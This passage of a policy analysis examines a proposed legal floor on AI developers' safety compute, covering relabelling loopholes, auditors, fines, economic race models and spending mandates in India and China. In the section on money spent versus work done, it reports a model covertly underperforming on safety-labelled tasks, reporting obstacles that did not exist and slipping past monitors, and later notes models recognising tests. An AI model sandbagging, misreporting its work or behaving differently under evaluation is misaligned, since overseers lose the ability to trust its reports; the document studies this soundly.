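Dollar figures for compute depend on internal prices. A developer that owns its chips or rents them in bulk decides what to charge each team for an hour of use. If the example developer charged its safety team twice the usual rate, its reported safety compute would rise from $1.2bn to $2.4bn without any increase in computing. The law could require one price for all teams, but auditors would then have to check all of the company's internal billing.

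Measuring chip time avoids the need for prices but has its own loophole. An hour on a five-year-old chip does a small fraction of the work of an hour on a new one, so a firm could fill its quota with old hardware that no other team wanted. Counting operations instead of hours mostly fixes this. Chip time also leaves out staff, so a firm that hired 200 more safety researchers would get no credit. For a first rule, compute, perhaps with a separate allowance for staff and grants, still seems the better unit because a regulator can check it against physical equipment. Profit or market value would be worse than either because they are hard for outsiders to assess.

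The drafters must also choose whether to base the requirement on research compute or all compute. A firm can shrink a research base by relabeling research. If the example developer relabels $5bn of research compute as "serving customers", its research base falls to $15bn. If the law uses the previous year's figure, next year's requirement then falls from $4bn to $3bn, and the firm needs to relabel only $1.8bn of reliability work as safety to comply, instead of $2.8bn.

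A developer can do this relabelling without lying. The AI Futures Project describes a developer that has an outside company use its model to generate training data, then takes the filtered data back. The compute serves a customer but helps improve the developer's next model. Training on ordinary customers' usage logs has a similar effect. The group proposes forbidding developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, which would also stop some ordinary product improvement.

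Using all compute as the base removes the incentive, because moving chips between research and customers leaves the total at $32bn. To require the same $4bn, the law would set the floor at 12.5% of all compute instead of 20% of research compute. The drawback is that a firm would have to do more safety research whenever it sold more. If the example developer doubled its customer compute to $24bn, its requirement would rise to $5.5bn even if its research compute stayed the same. Some lawmakers might favor this, since more users can create more ways for things to go wrong.

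### What compute records can show

Compute is easier to inspect than most research inputs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists facts that inspectors can verify now or will be able to soon. These include how much compute a developer has, where its chips are, and how it divides them between training and inference (running a finished model). Inspectors can use audits, software records that are hard to falsify, devices attached to the hardware, and protected whistleblowers.

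The hardware devices include power meters and monitors on the connections between chips. They help distinguish training from inference because a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, while a model answering customers runs on smaller groups of chips that work separately. The distinction is becoming less clear, though, because in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores, much of the compute goes to running the model. Part of a training run can therefore look from outside like a model answering customers.

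None of these devices reveals what is being computed, a limit the brief states explicitly for power and bandwidth monitors. Future chips might be able to prove any chosen property of a computation without exposing secrets. Experts' estimates for developing such hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never.

An auditor could know exactly what computation a firm ran and still not know its purpose. Suppose a firm used 5,000 chips for a week to train a model to write better code. The log would look the same whether the firm wanted a better coding product or a model on which to test a method of catching sabotaged software. To find out, the auditor would have to read the project proposal, question the staff and track what the firm did with the results. Finding the results in a product would not settle the question, because a firm should put good safety methods into its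 products too.

The UN brief considers checks between rival states, which are harder than one country checking its own companies. A domestic regulator can inspect sites and punish false records, but it still has to find all the chips. The brief warns that developers can rent data centre capacity in other jurisdictions, so a floor on compute would have to cover rented chips and affiliated companies. Auditors could compare the developer's figures with invoices from cloud providers.

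### Who would check

California created two tiers of AI auditor in September 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under one law, AB 1405, anyone conducting a "covered" AI audit from January 2029 must register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls a developer needs to comply with state law. If a spending floor became state law, an audit of the records behind the safety share would probably be covered. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company.

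SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of independent verification organisations, which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risk. They may charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess, but may not take any payment that depends on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law gave the agency until January 2028 to write the selection criteria, but the governor brought the deadline forward to May 2027.

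Checking compliance with a spending floor would take both accounting and risk expertise. Accountants can trace chip hours through a company's records, and AB 1405 gives licensed accounting firms an easier route to meeting some of its requirements. A risk specialist is better placed to judge whether a project labelled "interpretability" is actually interpretability work. A floor in force from January 2028 would start a year before auditors must register, so unregistered firms might do the first year's audits.

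Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 explicitly leaves audits voluntary and offers only a mild incentive, since a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Becker's bill would therefore have to create its own audit requirement. The agency's November recommendations go further than the current laws. According to Wiblin, state-licensed evaluators would get full access to people and information at every major developer, and the state would see their findings unredacted. The company would have to prove its compliance, rather than the evaluator having to prove a breach. For a spending floor, this shift in the burden of proof could matter more than the size of the fine, because the company knows what its experiments were for and the auditor has to guess.

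Auditors who depend on developers for work may be reluctant to upset them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. CalMatters reports that the state's advisers suggested having officials assign evaluations, so that companies would no longer choose their own examiners. That seems a sound idea, but it wouldn't increase the number of auditors, and Wiblin warns that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth.

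The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would report on the largest developers at least every six months, and would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request. If a developer materially restricted access, the verifier would have to describe the restriction in its report. The commerce department could also order an extra assessment at any time. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill would protect verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

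These verifiers would judge a developer's safety plans and practices. The bill sets no spending share for them to check, but they would have the access needed to check one. The AI Futures Project wants even closer oversight, with auditors who work inside the company like privileged employees. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties for lying were harsh.

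### Fines and the gain from underspending

Current penalties are far smaller than the sums a spending floor would involve. SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. A large developer commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Underspending is not on the list, so a floor would need its own penalty clause. If legislators copied the $1m figure, the example developer could pay less than a two-thousandth of its $2.8bn gap instead of closing it.

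The FRONTIER Act has the same $1m maximum but treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate one, so fines could reach $365m a year. The largest maximum fine in recent proposals is in the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) puts that maximum at $20m a day, or $7.3bn over a year. The bill does not address safety spending, but its fine is a useful comparison.

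A fine deters a firm that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the firm gains by breaking the rule. The table applies this to the example developer's $2.8bn shortfall. The last row uses an invented fine of one and a half times the shortfall.

| Maximum fine | Total for one year | Compared with the $2.8bn gap | Chance of paying needed to deter |
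|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | 0.04% | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation continuing all year | $365m | 13% | Even certainty is not enough |
| AI Kill Switch Act, every day for a year | $7.3bn | 261% | 38% |
| One and a half times the shortfall | $4.2bn | 150% | 67% |

The calculation leaves out reputation, which would make a firm more careful, and the race between developers. A firm that would have met the requirement by taking chips from capability research saves no cash by underspending, but it avoids cutting that research by 15%, and its managers may value that at more than $2.8bn.

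Very large fines are hard to use. A $7.3bn penalty would take almost a quarter of the example developer's cash and raise its yearly loss from $2bn to $9.3bn. An official who feared wrecking the company might settle for much less or extend the deadline, and a firm that expected this would take the threat less seriously. A daily fine also doesn't depend on how far a firm fell short, so a firm $10m below the floor could face the same maximum as one $2.8bn below it. A penalty set at a multiple of the shortfall fits a spending rule better, and legislators can raise the multiple if they expect auditors to miss a lot.

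A higher penalty multiple does not help if the firm has broken no rule. SB 53 exempts false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Under a similar exemption, the managers who reclassified $3bn of reliability work as safety spending could argue, with some justification, that a model which follows instructions is safer. A list of what counts as safety spending, with a rule for work that serves both safety and other purposes, would remove most of that defence.

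Court orders may work better than fines against a firm that is shorter on time than on money. The FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General seek an injunction as well as a penalty. Wiblin describes a stronger version in the California recommendations, in which a court could require proof of compliance before any further model development. For a developer in a close race, a month's delay might cost more than any fine in the table. But a judge might hesitate to stop a company's main business over a disputed accounting category.

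### Money spent and work done

Even if the definitions hold, the auditors are honest and the firm devotes $4bn of compute to safety research, it may get much less than $4bn of research, since AI systems now do much of the work and may not put full effort into it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, put less effort into safety research than into similar work with a different label. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the company's account of how its researchers first noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist.

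OpenAI then ran a controlled test, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings. OpenAI's researchers took the same code and changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. Scored against hidden lists, the model completed about 10% of the items under the safety label and about 16% under the capability label. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

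Open refusals explain little of the gap, which was still 5 points after the researchers removed them. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they also removed every case where the model's written reasoning included even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no sign that the model was strategically obstructing safety research. It thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation but has not established the cause.

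If all of the example developer's safety work suffered in the same proportion, its $4bn would buy about as much progress as $2.5bn of capability research. That is a rough upper estimate of the loss, since people still do part of the research, the test covered only coding tasks, and OpenAI may well fix the fault. An auditor counting chips would still credit the full $4bn. Even the company's own monitors mostly failed to flag the problem. One researcher using the model to study sabotage by AI systems got nowhere for days, then made quick progress after switching to another model. Those days would all have counted towards a spending floor.

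The experiment raises another problem for auditors. If changing names and comments is enough to turn a safety task into a capability task, a firm can relabel its own projects the same way, and an auditor who relies on the code and its documentation will see whichever label the firm chose.

The law could regulate results and ignore spending. The FRONTIER Act leans that way, because its verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. To judge this, they would have to estimate the probability and size of events that have never happened. The AI Futures Project, which prefers a legal limit on risk, suggests about 1% per company per month as an illustration. It assumes that unregulated development would carry a 75% chance of AI systems permanently seizing control, and that regulation could cut this to about 40%. Another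 assessor could defend very different numbers. Aviation regulators allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they can check that figure against a long record of real flights.

Tests of the models themselves are becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI's safety documentation (reviewed in detail in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result gives a regulator little information about how the model will behave once deployed.

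A risk limit also rewards a firm for being safe this month, and the AI Futures Project concedes that such a limit may do little for research that takes years to produce results. A spending floor requires firms to fund that research, if the definition counts it and auditors can recognise it.

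## What do economic models predict a spending floor would do?

A spending floor changes a firm's behaviour only if the firm would otherwise spend less. The example developer already devotes 6% of its research compute to safety, so a 5% floor would add some paperwork but no research. Similarly, Tsoy proves that a legal minimum safety level leaves every firm's investment unchanged if it is at or below the level that firms choose for commercial reasons. To predict what a higher floor would do, economists use models in which they write down what each firm wants and work out what it would choose.

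The benefit of a higher floor depends on how much each extra unit of compute improves safety. Gan assumes that half of a developer's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety compute. If s is the new amount of safety compute and s₀ the old amount, learning runs at ½ + ½√(s/s₀) times its old pace. The 20% floor raises the example developer's safety compute from $1.2bn to $4bn, a ratio of 3.33, so learning would run at ½ + ½ × 1.83 = 1.41 times the old pace. The square root is a guess because nobody has measured these returns, but diminishing returns seem likely if good ideas are scarce.

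### When a floor displaces other safety work

A spending floor can make one firm do more safety work without raising the total level of safety. In Tsoy's model, each business that uses a provider's AI aims for a fixed level of safety, the point at which another dollar of safety training would save less than a dollar in accidents, and does whatever work the provider hasn't done. Suppose that level is 100 units and the provider supplies 40, so each business adds 60. If the law makes the provider supply 70, each business adds 30, and the total is still 100. Only a requirement above 100 raises the total. The industry still gains, because the provider does once what every business would otherwise repeat. For catastrophic risks, businesses would probably cut back less in response to a floor, since few businesses that buy AI do anything about those risks.

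*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case where regulation lowers total safety. A developer builds a general model, a specialist adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening, and the two split the revenue. Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and the cost of an improvement grows with the square of its size. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the general model, the finished product, or both.

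Suppose the two firms split revenue evenly and a product with safety level T earns T. If the general developer raises safety by x, it pays x². Raising x slightly earns it ½ per unit and costs it 2x per unit, so it stops at x = 0.25. The specialist has the same revenue share and costs, so it adds another 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. Now suppose the law requires a safety level of 0.49, and only the specialist has to meet it.

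1. The specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 or leave the market.
2. The general developer works out what would happen if it did no safety work at all. The specialist would receive 0.245 and pay 0.49² = 0.2401, so it would still make a tiny profit and would comply.
3. The general developer would then earn 0.245 at no cost, which beats 0.1875.
4. It therefore stops its safety work, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

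The fall is small only because this floor is so close to the old level. With the same even split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the floor, so safety falls by at most a quarter. Below 0.375 the general developer prefers to carry on as before, and above 0.50 the floor raises safety. When Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule, the general developer takes about 88% of the revenue, the specialist breaks even, and safety still drops to 0.49. They prove that for any split that gives both firms some revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone will backfire.

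Covering both firms works much better than covering only one. If the law requires 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the finished product, each firm contributes 0.5, safety doubles to 1, and each earns 0.25, more than either earns without the law. The firms could agree to this on their own, but each would then have a reason to cut back, because it pays the full cost of its own work and gets half of the revenue. The law prevents that. A floor of 0.5 on the general developer alone would raise safety to 0.75 but cost that developer a third of its profit.

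The floor backfires because the specialist's minimum applies to the finished product, so the specialist must make up any work the general developer drops. Becker's bill and the AI Futures Project's proposal would instead set a minimum for each firm's own spending. If the specialist had to contribute a set amount of its own, the general developer would gain nothing by cutting back, because every unit it dropped would reduce the product's safety and the revenue. It would keep contributing 0.25, and a weak floor would do no harm.

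Tsoy also finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, bargaining and competition. Their specialist adds the same 0.25 of safety however safe the model it receives, whereas Tsoy's businesses top up to a target. Topping up seems closer to real behaviour for everyday errors, since a business that buys a safer model has less left to fix. A bigger problem is that both papers assume customers pay for safety, which they may not do when the danger is rare and falls mostly on other people.

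### What a floor does to a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, drop the paying customers and have developers compete for a single prize. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its performance divided by everyone's total performance. Safety determines the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, and in a disaster nobody collects the prize and every developer pays a cost. The safety odds s depend on safety compute Xₛ and performance compute Xₚ:

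s = K × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

K is a constant. A 1% increase in safety compute raises the odds of safety by about α%, and a 1% increase in performance compute raises performance by about β%. Safety becomes harder as systems improve, so a 1% increase in performance lowers the odds of safety by about θ%.

The model's main condition is that, when developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes the race safer if and only if θ > α/β. This means that better performance must erode safety quickly enough to outweigh what safety compute can repair. In that case, developers that can afford less of everything end up safer. Otherwise, a chip tax makes the race less safe, because developers cut safety work along with performance work.

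Unlike a chip tax, a floor does not discourage safety work, but the same condition determines whether a fixed percentage is enough. If a developer multiplies all its research compute by c and keeps its safety share constant, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ). The table shows results for α = β = 0.5 and a developer that starts with odds of 3 to 1 (a 75% chance of avoiding disaster) and quadruples its compute.

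| θ | Safety odds multiply by | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 68% |

When θ is 1.5, a developer that meets its spending floor every year still becomes more dangerous. If its performance compute rose fourfold, it would have to increase safety compute eightfold to keep the risk constant, raising safety's share of compute from 20% to 33%.

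The formula also gives a rough estimate of what would happen if the example developer met the 20% floor by taking chips from capability research. Safety compute rises by a factor of 3.33, and performance compute falls to 0.85 of its old level. With θ = 1, the safety odds multiply by 1.83 × 1.08 = 1.98, so a 75% chance of avoiding disaster becomes about 86%. Almost all of the gain comes from the added safety compute rather than the slower research. Performance falls by about 8%, and the developer's chance of winning against an equal rival that the law does not cover drops from 50% to 48%. The 48% figure assumes that a slightly weaker developer wins only slightly less often. If the better model takes the whole market, an 8% gap could be decisive.

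Nobody knows the value of θ, which is the model's main weakness as a guide to policy. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that models trained to be helpful and harmless improve in a similar way as they grow, but that is weak evidence about systems that might deceive their developers. They also checked their claims by solving the model at many parameter values rather than proving them.

A government could subsidise compute instead of setting a spending floor. In the models, if the subsidy is large enough that rivals can no longer compete, the favoured developer can win while being careful, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. But a moderate subsidy often does harm. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival can lead the rival to cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the added risk.

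In Tsoy's model, a government subsidy for safety work raises the total only if it goes to whoever does the last unit of that work. While businesses are topping up the provider's work, paying the provider to do more leaves the total unchanged. Paying half of the businesses' safety costs raises their target by about 41% if accidents fall in proportion to safety data. Once the provider does all the work, the subsidy should go to the provider. A fine for accidents also raises investment without using public money, but it cuts the firms' profits.

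*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. If more firms split the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, and success carries a higher risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where the three work, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

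In this model, one firm that can convincingly commit to more safety work leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A spending floor imposes that kind of commitment on every firm at once. The paper suggests this may be why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race. The model also helps explain why resource limits have mixed effects. More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner. With few competitors, they also leave room for safety and can lower the risk, but in a crowded race they raise it. A floor does not limit resources, though a small developer that had to buy extra compute to meet one would have less left for everything else. The model's weakest assumption for this question is that firms divide their resources only once, so it cannot show how a race changes as rivals pull ahead or fall behind.

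*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how firms adjust their speed over time. Two firms continuously choose a speed between a complete pause and full speed, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. When the firms are equally advanced, they both pause if the gap between capability and safety is small and race if it is large. Faster safety research does not remove the racing outcome, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. A floor may therefore do more good if it takes effect before the gap is wide, when firms might still slow down on their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper on compute, notes that restraint in this model is harder to sustain when firms hide their capabilities, so a law's reporting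 duties might matter as well as the percentage it requires firms to spend.

### Who should give up the compute?

A spending floor lets the firm choose whether to take chips from customers or from capability research. Gan examines which a regulator should prefer, using a model of one developer over an 18-month "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can do the work of a software engineer and ends when it outperforms top human experts. Without regulation, the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but will not let customers lose more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or let any capability arrive more than a year late.

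In Gan's scenario, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than a unit taken from customers, because it gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But taking chips from research also delays the end of the period, when the developer no longer needs capability research and can give those chips to customers. The developer loses a lot from this delay if customers could use all of those chips, but little if they could not.

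Gan derives a threshold from this. After giving up compute for the extra safety work, customers hold 35.2% of the total, and the model values their service as the square root of their share. If they then receive 95% of the compute at the end of the period, their service improves by √(0.95/0.352) − 1, or 64%. If they receive 45%, it improves by 13%. Taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value when the improvement would be under 34%, which happens when customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the compute. Above that threshold, the compute for extra safety work should come from customers, and below it, some should also come from capability research.

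Whether capability research or customers should give up compute for extra safety depends heavily on the model's inputs. If capability research uses more than 64% of a developer's compute, it should give up the compute regardless of how much customers could absorb, because each chip it loses then causes less delay. If it uses less than 42%, customers should give up the compute in every case. The example developer's research share is 59%, between the two thresholds. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that capability research should fund extra safety at such a firm. That 73% also covers free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below 64%. The result depends even more on how Gan values customer services. Replacing the square root with a fourth root moves the threshold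 from 63.5% to 240%, which means capability research should always give up the compute. An exponent of 0.75 lowers the threshold to 43%. A stricter regulator, willing to let customers lose more than about 30% of their services, should also take compute from capability research, since each further chip taken from customers hurts them more.

To meet a spending floor, a firm may cut a different activity from the one the regulator would choose. The example developer's potential loss of sales suggested that managers would cut research before taking chips from customers. But Gan reads Anthropic's stock market filing as evidence that the company sells less computing than customers would buy, to keep chips in research. Such a firm might meet a floor by rationing its customers further. A legislature that cares whether the chips come from research or customers would need a second rule, such as the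 AI Futures Project's minimum share for customers.

### The case for spending early

Gan finds that if customers can lose no more than 11.5% of their services, the timing of safety work matters more than who pays. The three rules in the table keep capability research at 50% and reduce customers' services by the full 11.5%.

| Rule | Safety share | Modelled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 5% throughout | 75% |
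| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Two steps | 25.8%, then 5% after the first 30% of capability progress | 52% |
| Twelve steps | More than a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Knowledge lowers the risk in every month after it is gained, so knowledge gained in the last month has almost no effect on it. Customers also lose less by giving up chips early. In the scenario, the developer's compute doubles every six months and its models improve, so a tenth of the compute provides far less service in month one than in month eighteen. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point.

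Gan presents these numbers as scenarios. The 75% chance of catastrophe is the AI Futures Project's assumption about unregulated development, and Gan sets the power of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut it to the 40% that the group expects with regulation. If the chance starts at 25% instead, early customer-funded safety work reduces it to 14%. In both cases the policy removes about half of the accumulated risk, although the drops in probability look very different. (If H is the risk added up over the period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the high case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the low one.) The model supports the halving rather than the specific probabilities, and the halving depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is.

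The argument for early spending relies on assumptions that may not hold. Gan assumes that better AI speeds up capability research tenfold over the period but, in the main case, does not speed up safety research. Later spending could be better if safety research became more than about three times as productive, and AI that accelerates capability research could plausibly accelerate safety research too. Gan also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. If it depended on the number of chips, the case for starting early would lose part of its support. There are practical reasons to wait as well. The AI Futures Project plans to start its floor at about 5% and raise it later, the reverse of what Gan recommends.

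Gan's results are more encouraging for a legislature that must choose a percentage before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tested constant shares against 13 possible versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work did not also improve capabilities, the share chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best choice made knowing the technology. Where safety work did improve capabilities, the loss from choosing in advance reached almost 6 points with the same 11.5% limit on lost services. Legislators therefore have another reason to care about how a law treats work that serves both aims. However, if the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff period, the chosen share leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

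### Where the models agree and conflict

The models with several firms mostly support a rule that covers everyone. Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all find cases where a common constraint leaves the firms better off, because each firm would do more if it could be sure that the others would too. All the models assume that extra safety effort reduces risk, so they cannot be evidence that it does. They also assume that firms do the work they report, whereas a real firm could relabel its existing research as safety work.

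The models give opposite results on how competition affects safety. Tsoy finds that competing businesses invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, since a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competition shifts effort from safety to speed. Both could be right, because Tsoy models toxic output and bad advice, which cost the firm that causes them, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a catastrophe that hurts every firm equally. A floor that counts only work on catastrophic risk would therefore add more safety work than one that also counts work on everyday errors.

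The models also conflict on timing. As Gan acknowledges, some economic growth models imply that society should put more effort into safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption becomes less valuable while survival does not. Gan's model gives a unit of service the same weight at every date, and its takeoff period lasts only 18 months. That treatment seems more suitable for a floor meant to cover such a period, but a permanent law might reasonably raise its percentage over time.

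Most of these models leave out bankruptcy. Tsoy's provider leaves the market when it can no longer make a profit, and Laufer's firms can decline to take part, but neither has debts or bills falling due. Jensen and colleagues do not let developers leave the race at all, and Gan's model contains no prices. Buying new safety compute raises the example developer's yearly loss from $2bn to $4.8bn, but that would make no difference in any of these four models. Jensen and colleagues also make every developer pay the full cost of a disaster, however large, while a real company can lose no more than it owns. A developer close to failure would therefore have less to lose from a disaster than their model implies, and a costly floor could bring a developer closer to failure.

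## What happened when other industries were made to spend a minimum?

Some of these predictions can be compared with what firms did when governments set spending minimums elsewhere. India pushes large firms to spend 2% of their profits on social causes. China cut taxes for firms whose research spending reached a set share of sales. The United States makes health insurers spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care. In California, the state regulator approves safety budgets for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility whose gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010. Auditors later compared those budgets with what the company spent. Only the PG&E case involves money meant for safety, and it also has the weakest evidence of the four.

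| Case | Minimum | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| India | 2% of average pre-tax profit | The firm must explain why |
| China | 3%, 4% or 6% of sales, depending on size | The firm pays a higher tax rate |
| US health insurers | 80% or 85% of premiums | The insurer refunds the difference |
| PG&E | Budgets approved by the regulator | Critics can raise it when the company next asks for money |

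### India: more spending, except from the leaders

Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 took effect in the fiscal year ending March 2015. It covers any firm with net worth above 5bn rupees (about $77m), sales above 10bn rupees or net profit above 50m rupees (about $770,000). A covered firm must spend at least 2% of its average pre-tax profit over three years on causes such as education, health or the environment, or explain why it did not. The fine for doing neither is 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each later day, or less than $6,000 a year. The firm's officers can owe the fine too.

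Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared covered firms with uncovered ones before and after the law. The share of covered firms that spent anything on social causes rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Spending per covered firm rose by about 6m rupees, or 9% of what the average spender had reported the year before. Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing spending figures as zero, and most firms had not published any before the law, so part of the rise may come from better reporting.

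There was little sign that firms held their profits just under the 50m threshold to escape the law. That is mildly reassuring for laws like SB 53, which put heavier duties on developers above a revenue threshold.

The data are better for India's largest firms because the securities regulator had already told the top 100 to disclose their social spending. Dharmapala and Khanna found usable figures for 55 of them.

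| | 45 firms that had spent under 2% | 10 firms that had spent 2% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of profit, year before the law | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Average share of profit, first year of the law | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Total spending, year before | 14.1bn rupees | 16.4bn rupees |
| Total spending, first year | 22.6bn rupees | 13.0bn rupees |

Cuts by the firms that had been spending the most offset 40% of the increase from all other firms. Total spending still rose by 16%, but the law's minimum seems to have acted as a ceiling for the firms that made those cuts.

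Ten firms is a tiny sample, and the law covered all the largest firms, so there was no comparison group. High spenders' spending might have fallen back towards the average even without the law. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this with firms that had spent between 1% and 2%, above the typical level of about 1%. A return to the average would have lowered these firms' spending, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points. After the law, firms also clustered at exactly 2%, which a return to the average would not explain.

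One possible reason is that firms had used social spending to stand out. Suppose good firms spent 4% when others spent nothing. Once everyone spends 2%, a good firm might need to spend 8% to stand out as much as before, and it may decide that this isn't worth the money. Another possible reason is that firms treat a number in a statute as a target. Dharmapala and Khanna mention that after a 1993 US tax rule limited the deduction for an executive's salary to $1m, some firms that had been paying less raised the salary to $1m.

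Both explanations could apply to AI. A developer known for careful work may attract staff and customers partly because its rivals do less, and a required minimum would narrow that difference. Publishing spending figures may not be enough to prevent this, because the ten Indian firms disclosed their spending in both years.

Later research supports the finding that leaders cut back. *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) found that firms which had spent voluntarily reduced their spending once the law covered them. They advertised more, probably to make up for the lost reputation, but their share prices and operating performance still fell. Columbia Business School, describing an earlier draft, says their social spending fell by 67%. The ten large firms cut theirs by only about a fifth, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

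The law lets firms that spend less than 2% explain why, and many did. Of 53 large firms whose reports Dharmapala and Khanna could use, only about a third reached 2% in the first year. The rest gave thin explanations, such as not having had time to find worthy causes. Columbia Business School reports that 37 of India's 100 largest companies were still under 2% two years after the law took effect. Indian firms now spend about 340bn rupees a year on social causes, according to IndiaSpend's *How India's Rs 34,000 Crore CSR Spending Is Distributed*, but larger firms still leave money unspent, and many route their spending through their own foundations. An AI developer could similarly meet a spending minimum by funding a friendly research institute.

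When the government first announced the rule in 2010, and people expected it to be strictly mandatory, firms just above the profit threshold lost 2.6% to 3.3% of their market value relative to firms just below it. Dharmapala and Khanna attribute roughly one percentage point of the loss to committees, consultants and paperwork.

This case may not carry over to AI, mainly because safety research is much closer to an AI developer's business than charity is to most firms'. A developer forced to do more safety research would get some useful results, so it might resist less. If the minimum were based on profit, a firm like the example developer, which loses $2bn a year, would also not have to spend anything.

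### China: how much of the increase was real

India's data provide little evidence on whether firms relabelled ordinary expenses. The best evidence comes from China's InnoCom programme, which taxed firms' income at 15%, instead of the standard 25%, if their research spending reached a set share of sales. From 2008 the share was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for firms with sales above 200m yuan (about $30m).

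Firms got the full tax cut only once their research spending reached a threshold. A large firm with 1bn yuan of sales and 50m yuan of profit got nothing for spending 29m yuan on research, but spending 1m yuan more, for a total of 30m, cut its tax bill by 5m yuan.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax returns from about 300,000 manufacturers a year between 2008 and 2011. Firms clustered only at the threshold for their own size. Large foreign-owned firms, which had other tax breaks until 2008, did not cluster before the reform but clearly clustered at 3% afterwards. This pattern is hard to explain unless firms were responding to the thresholds. The programme raised reported research in 2011 by 25% for large firms, 17% for medium firms and 10% for small ones, among firms in the range it affected.

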